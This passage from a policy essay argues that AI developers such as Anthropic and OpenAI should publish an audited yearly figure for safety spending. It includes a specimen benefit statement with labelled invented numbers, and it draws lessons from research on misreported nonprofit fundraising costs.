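A requirement to publish the statement and have it certified would be harder to reverse if it were in the charter or bylaws. Amending the charter normally requires board approval and a majority of stockholder votes, but stockholders can change the bylaws without the board. Anthropic's founders, with 50.1% of stockholder votes, could pass such a bylaw alone unless the charter sets a higher threshold. At OpenAI, the Foundation and Microsoft together held about 53% of the shares after the restructuring, which would be enough if each share carried one vote.

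The clause should name the safety spending figure that the certifier must check. The Delaware Code refers to certification of a company's promotion of its public benefit, so a certifier could otherwise approve the company's work in general without looking at its safety spending.

An attorney general could obtain the same result by agreement. OpenAI has already committed to Delaware and California that it will publish a yearly report, but the report doesn't have to include any numbers. One more sentence in those commitments could require OpenAI to report the share of its computing power used for safety. California could ask for this in a settlement of its lawsuit against OpenAI. Anthropic has no charity for an attorney general to supervise, so a similar condition would have to come from another kind of case.

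Anthropic's easiest route is its annual report. The company already defines one financial measure for itself. The National Law Review describes its "Run-Rate Revenue", which is usage fees from the preceding 28 days multiplied by 13, plus monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. A safety measure could be just as short, for example the chip-hours used for alignment research and testing in a calendar year, divided by all research chip-hours. (A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.)

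A safety figure should cover the same year as the audited accounts. Anthropic planned to give its run-rate revenue as of 31 October, a month after the end of the period in its accounts, so investors would have had to compare revenue figures for different dates.

### A specimen benefit statement

The short statement below fills the four statutory contents. Example AI PBC does not exist, and all the numbers are invented.

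**Specimen: Example AI PBC, benefit statement for 2027 and 2028**

*Objectives.* Example AI aims to find and correct dangerous behaviour in its models before releasing them, and to expand its safety research at least as fast as its other research.

Under the standards, the company measures the staff, computing power and money it uses solely for alignment research and for testing models for dangerous abilities, leaving out misuse filters and security. If work serves both safety and another purpose, the company reports it on a separate line and counts none of it as safety. It also reports how many models it tested before release.

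*Facts.*

| Measure (invented numbers) | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers, out of all research staff | 120 of 2,000 (6%) | 150 of 3,000 (5%) |
| Chip-hours for safety, out of all research chip-hours | 40 million of 500 million (8%) | 63 million of 900 million (7%) |
| Pay of safety researchers | $60 million | $75 million |
| Cost of safety computing | $80 million | $126 million |
| Total money spent solely on safety | $140 million | $201 million |
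| Work with shared purposes, not counted above | $90 million | $240 million |
| Models tested before release | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

*Assessment.* Example AI tested every model before release. It did not meet its objective for safety research, because computing for safety grew by 58% and computing for other research by 82%.

Example AI could have truthfully said in a press release that it had increased its safety spending by 44%. A stockholder who read the statement instead would also learn that safety's share of both staff and computing power had fallen.

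The line for shared work matters almost as much as the total. If Example AI had done the same work but counted all of the shared work as safety, its total would have been $230 million in 2027 and $441 million in 2028, an increase of 92%.

### The $10 million training run

Suppose a developer spends $10 million on training a model to follow instructions more reliably. Customers find the new model more useful because it makes fewer mistakes in long tasks. It is also better behaved, since it is less likely to ignore a user's limits or delete files it was told to leave alone. The amount that counts as safety spending depends on the rule:

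| Rule | Safety spending | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count only work with no other purpose | $0 | It leaves out training that may do more for safety than many separate projects |
| Split shared costs equally | $5 million | The 50% is arbitrary |
| Count all work that has a safety purpose | $10 million | A developer could find a safety purpose for almost any training run |

The choice of rule matters more as shared work grows. If the developer has a research budget of $2 billion, spends $100 million of it solely on safety, and carries out twenty of these training runs, its safety share is 5% under the first rule, 10% under the second and 15% under the third.

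More precise rules also have problems. The developer could split the cost by type of training example, so that if 20% of the examples taught the model to respect limits, $2 million would count. But some examples take much more computing power than others. The developer could instead count only the extra cost of the safety examples, which might give $1 million, but it would have to guess what the run would have cost without them.

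Charities have argued about the same problem for decades, because a newsletter can teach people about a disease and also ask them for money. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charities' Zero-Sum Filing Game*, charities fought rules that made them count part of the cost of such newsletters as fundraising. Many wanted to treat the newsletters as program materials, which would have made them look more efficient.

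*Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2006) uses an imaginary charity to show how much splitting a cost between fundraising and programs can matter. The charity pays telemarketers $18,750. Programs make up 58% of its expenses if it counts the whole fee as fundraising, and 66% if it assigns half the fee to programs.

US accountants adopted a stricter rule, SOP 98-2, in 1998. A charity can split the cost of a mailing only if the mailing's purpose, audience and content all meet certain tests. If any of them fails, the whole cost counts as fundraising, the category charities most want to keep small.

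An AI developer could follow the same principle by counting shared work as $0 in its main safety figure and reporting the full cost of that work on the next line, as Example AI does. Readers who prefer an equal split could then add half of that cost. The main figure would probably be too low, but the developer could not raise it just by describing ordinary training as safety work.

### How reliable are expense labels in nonprofit returns?

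Fundraising costs offer the best evidence on how charities use labelled expense categories, because Form 990 has a column for them and researchers have repeatedly checked it. The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising* describes research by Indiana University and the Urban Institute. The researchers found that 37% of nonprofits with at least $50,000 in private contributions in 2000 reported no fundraising or special event costs, as did over 18% of those that raised $5 million or more.

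Snyder (2012) reports a similar result from a later count by Scripps Howard News Service. Of 37,987 nonprofits that had each collected at least $1 million, 15,389 (41%) claimed to have spent nothing on fundraising.

A nonprofit can correctly report zero fundraising expenses if volunteers or a related organisation do its fundraising. *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations* (Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman, 2006) tested whether reported zeros were genuine and found that misreporting explained at least some of them. According to Keating and colleagues' description of the study, evidence on the internet suggested that some of the nonprofits reporting zero were raising money.

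Krishnan and colleagues also found that misreporting was more common where managers had more to gain from it, through their pay or donations. It was less common among nonprofits that used an outside accountant, and SOP 98-2 reduced it. These findings suggest that clear rules and outside accountants make the figures more accurate but don't remove the incentive to misreport.

Keating and colleagues used a more direct test. Many states require professional telemarketers to report how much they raised for each charity and how much they passed on. The researchers collected these reports from eight states and matched them with the charities' own returns. Removing duplicates and unusable records left 4,063 yearly returns from 1,382 nonprofits.

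The researchers concluded that charities had left their telemarketers' fees out of 27% of the returns, because those returns showed either less in contributions than the telemarketers had raised or no fundraising expenses at all. Of the remaining 2,954 returns, 12% showed less fundraising expense than the telemarketers had charged, so the charities seemed to have put part of the fees in another category. Some of these charities may have followed the rules for shared costs, but the researchers doubted that all of them had.

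The published version of *Misreporting Fundraising* gives a much higher failure rate, finding that 74% of filings did not report telemarketing expenses properly. The difference probably reflects a change in the test or the sample. The exact rate is uncertain, but both versions found a serious problem in a category with clear rules.

Keating and colleagues attribute the missing fees more to weak accounting than to dishonesty. The charities that left them out were small, with median assets of about $255,000, compared with $3.5 million for the others. The Urban Institute's research found that some organisations hid costs deliberately, but just as often they lacked the resources to keep proper records, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Study Examines Causes Behind Reporting Errors on Federal Tax Returns* (2005).

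Anthropic and OpenAI can afford excellent accountants, so they should make fewer innocent mistakes than a small charity would. But they could have a stronger incentive to choose flattering categories, because a high safety figure might please regulators, staff and the public. The findings about managers' incentives are therefore more relevant to them than the findings about weak bookkeeping.

A safety figure would also be harder to check than telemarketing fees. Keating and colleagues could find errors because the telemarketers had reported the same transactions to the states. A cloud provider knows how much computing power it sold to an AI developer, but usually not which experiments were about safety. A comparable second record exists only for safety work that a developer pays someone else to do.

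### What an audit or a narrower check would add

Audits seem to improve reporting considerably. Keating and colleagues estimate that being audited raised a charity's chance of reporting its telemarketing proceeds properly by 34.2 percentage points, after controlling for size and several other characteristics. Paying for outside accounting help had no clear effect in their data. Krishnan and colleagues did find an effect, possibly because their earlier study did not separate audits from help with preparing the return.

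These are associations, so part of the effect may come from the kind of charity that gets audited. *The Effects of Governance on the Financial Reporting Quality of Nonprofit Organizations* (Yetman and Yetman, 2004) found that nonprofits with stronger governance tended to report better in general.

Even audited accounts can put spending in the wrong category. CFO (2007) describes an organisation that reported no fundraising costs in its audited financial statements. *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits* describes another whose audited accounts showed more than $500,000 in fundraising expenses. Nobody there had noticed a related reporting error until researchers asked about it almost a year later. Nonprofit Accounting Basics warns that people who judge charities by their spending ratios assume the auditor has confirmed the split between categories, but that too often the split does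 not reflect what the organisation did.

An auditor gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole and can accept errors too small to matter to people who read the accounts. Suppose Anthropic's auditor set the limit for such errors at 1% of operating costs. For a period like the first half of 2026, the limit would be about $170 million. The most reasonable estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety computing for those months was $356 million, so almost half of that amount could be wrong without affecting the auditor's opinion. If an accountant checked the safety figure alone and set the limit at 5% of it, the limit would be about $18 million.

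A developer could choose among four kinds of engagement:

| Engagement | What the accountant does | What readers get |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of accounts that include the figure in a note | Tests the accounts as a whole | High assurance about the accounts, but possibly little testing of the safety figure |
| Examination of the safety figure | Tests the figure against the company's published definition | High assurance about that figure |
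| Review of the safety figure | Mostly asks managers questions and looks for odd results | Limited assurance |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out a list of checks chosen in advance | The results of each check, with no overall opinion |

Agreed-upon procedures could be a useful start while developers still disagree about definitions, although they are not assurance in the strict sense. An accountant could compare total chip-hours with suppliers' invoices, compare the list of safety researchers with the payroll, and check a random sample of 100 computing jobs labelled as safety against the published definition. If 7 of the 100 did not fit, the error rate for all such jobs would probably be between 3% and 14%. For Example AI in 2028, that would mean removing roughly 2 million to 9 million of its 63 million safety chip-hours, assuming the jobs were of similar size.

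An accountant may not be able to tell which experiments were about safety, so a technical reviewer, such as one of the outside evaluators Anthropic plans to bring in, would have to sort the sample.

Some technical reviewers have already criticised a developer publicly. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that a survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing. A safety percentage would benefit from similar scrutiny.

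### Objections to publishing a figure

In many projects, safety research and capability research are the same work, so developers may object that any line between them is arbitrary. A figure can still be useful if the developer publishes where it draws the line and keeps it in the same place from year to year. Anthropic has already drawn such a line to produce its 6% figure.

Outsiders have also tried to separate safety research from capabilities research with much less information. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* collected the titles of AI companies' research publications and used a language model to estimate whether each was about safety, capabilities or something else. The results measure publications, which can cost very different amounts, and the project warns that Google DeepMind's index of papers is not comparable with the posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. A developer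 could make a much better estimate from its own computing logs and staff lists.

If a developer spent $200 million solely on safety and $5 billion on work with shared purposes, readers would know only that its safety spending was between $200 million and $5.2 billion. They could still use the lower number to tell whether dedicated safety teams were growing, but it would be a poor estimate of total safety spending.

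Companies might also pad the figure to reach a target, which the research on fundraising costs makes a serious concern. Example AI would have needed another 9 million chip-hours of safety work in 2028 to keep safety's share of its research computing at 8%. It could have made up the difference by relabelling ordinary research or rerunning old safety tests. A check of the computing logs should catch the relabelling. The repeated tests would count as safety work in the records, and only a technical reviewer could tell that they were pointless.

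Publishing the figure without a numerical target would reduce the temptation. A PBC's board must set objectives for its benefit statement, but it could set them for results, such as correcting every serious flaw found in testing, and report resources without a target. The company should also recalculate earlier years whenever it changes its definition, so that reclassified work does not look like an increase. Some pressure would remain, because newspapers would compare companies' percentages even if no company had set a target.

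A weekly safety share might also show rivals when a developer had started a large training run, because the share would suddenly drop. A yearly share published several months later would reveal much less. Anthropic evidently thought the risk was acceptable when it published its one-week figure, and Business Today reports that Anthropic suggested other AI companies could regularly publish comparable figures.

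More troubling, rivals might use the figure to justify spending less. If Anthropic's competitors devoted 2% of their research computing to safety, its investors might ask why it needed 6%. Publication could also increase spending, since the company with the lowest share would attract criticism and might lose staff who care about safety. Until several developers have published comparable figures, we can only guess which effect would be stronger.

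Finally, spending does not measure safety. A developer that invented a better testing method might spend less and find more dangerous behaviour.

Charities already report results as well as spending on Form 990. The IRS tells them to describe their programs with specific measurements, such as the number of clients served or publications issued. If the output is intangible, as in research, they must explain what the work is meant to achieve. A developer could likewise report its safety spending alongside the number of models it tested, the serious problems it found before release and the incidents that happened afterwards.

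Even without those results, the figure would show whether a developer provided the resources it had promised. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was about computing power, not about how safe its models would become. A clearly defined, independently checked yearly figure could have shown whether the Superalignment team was receiving its share.
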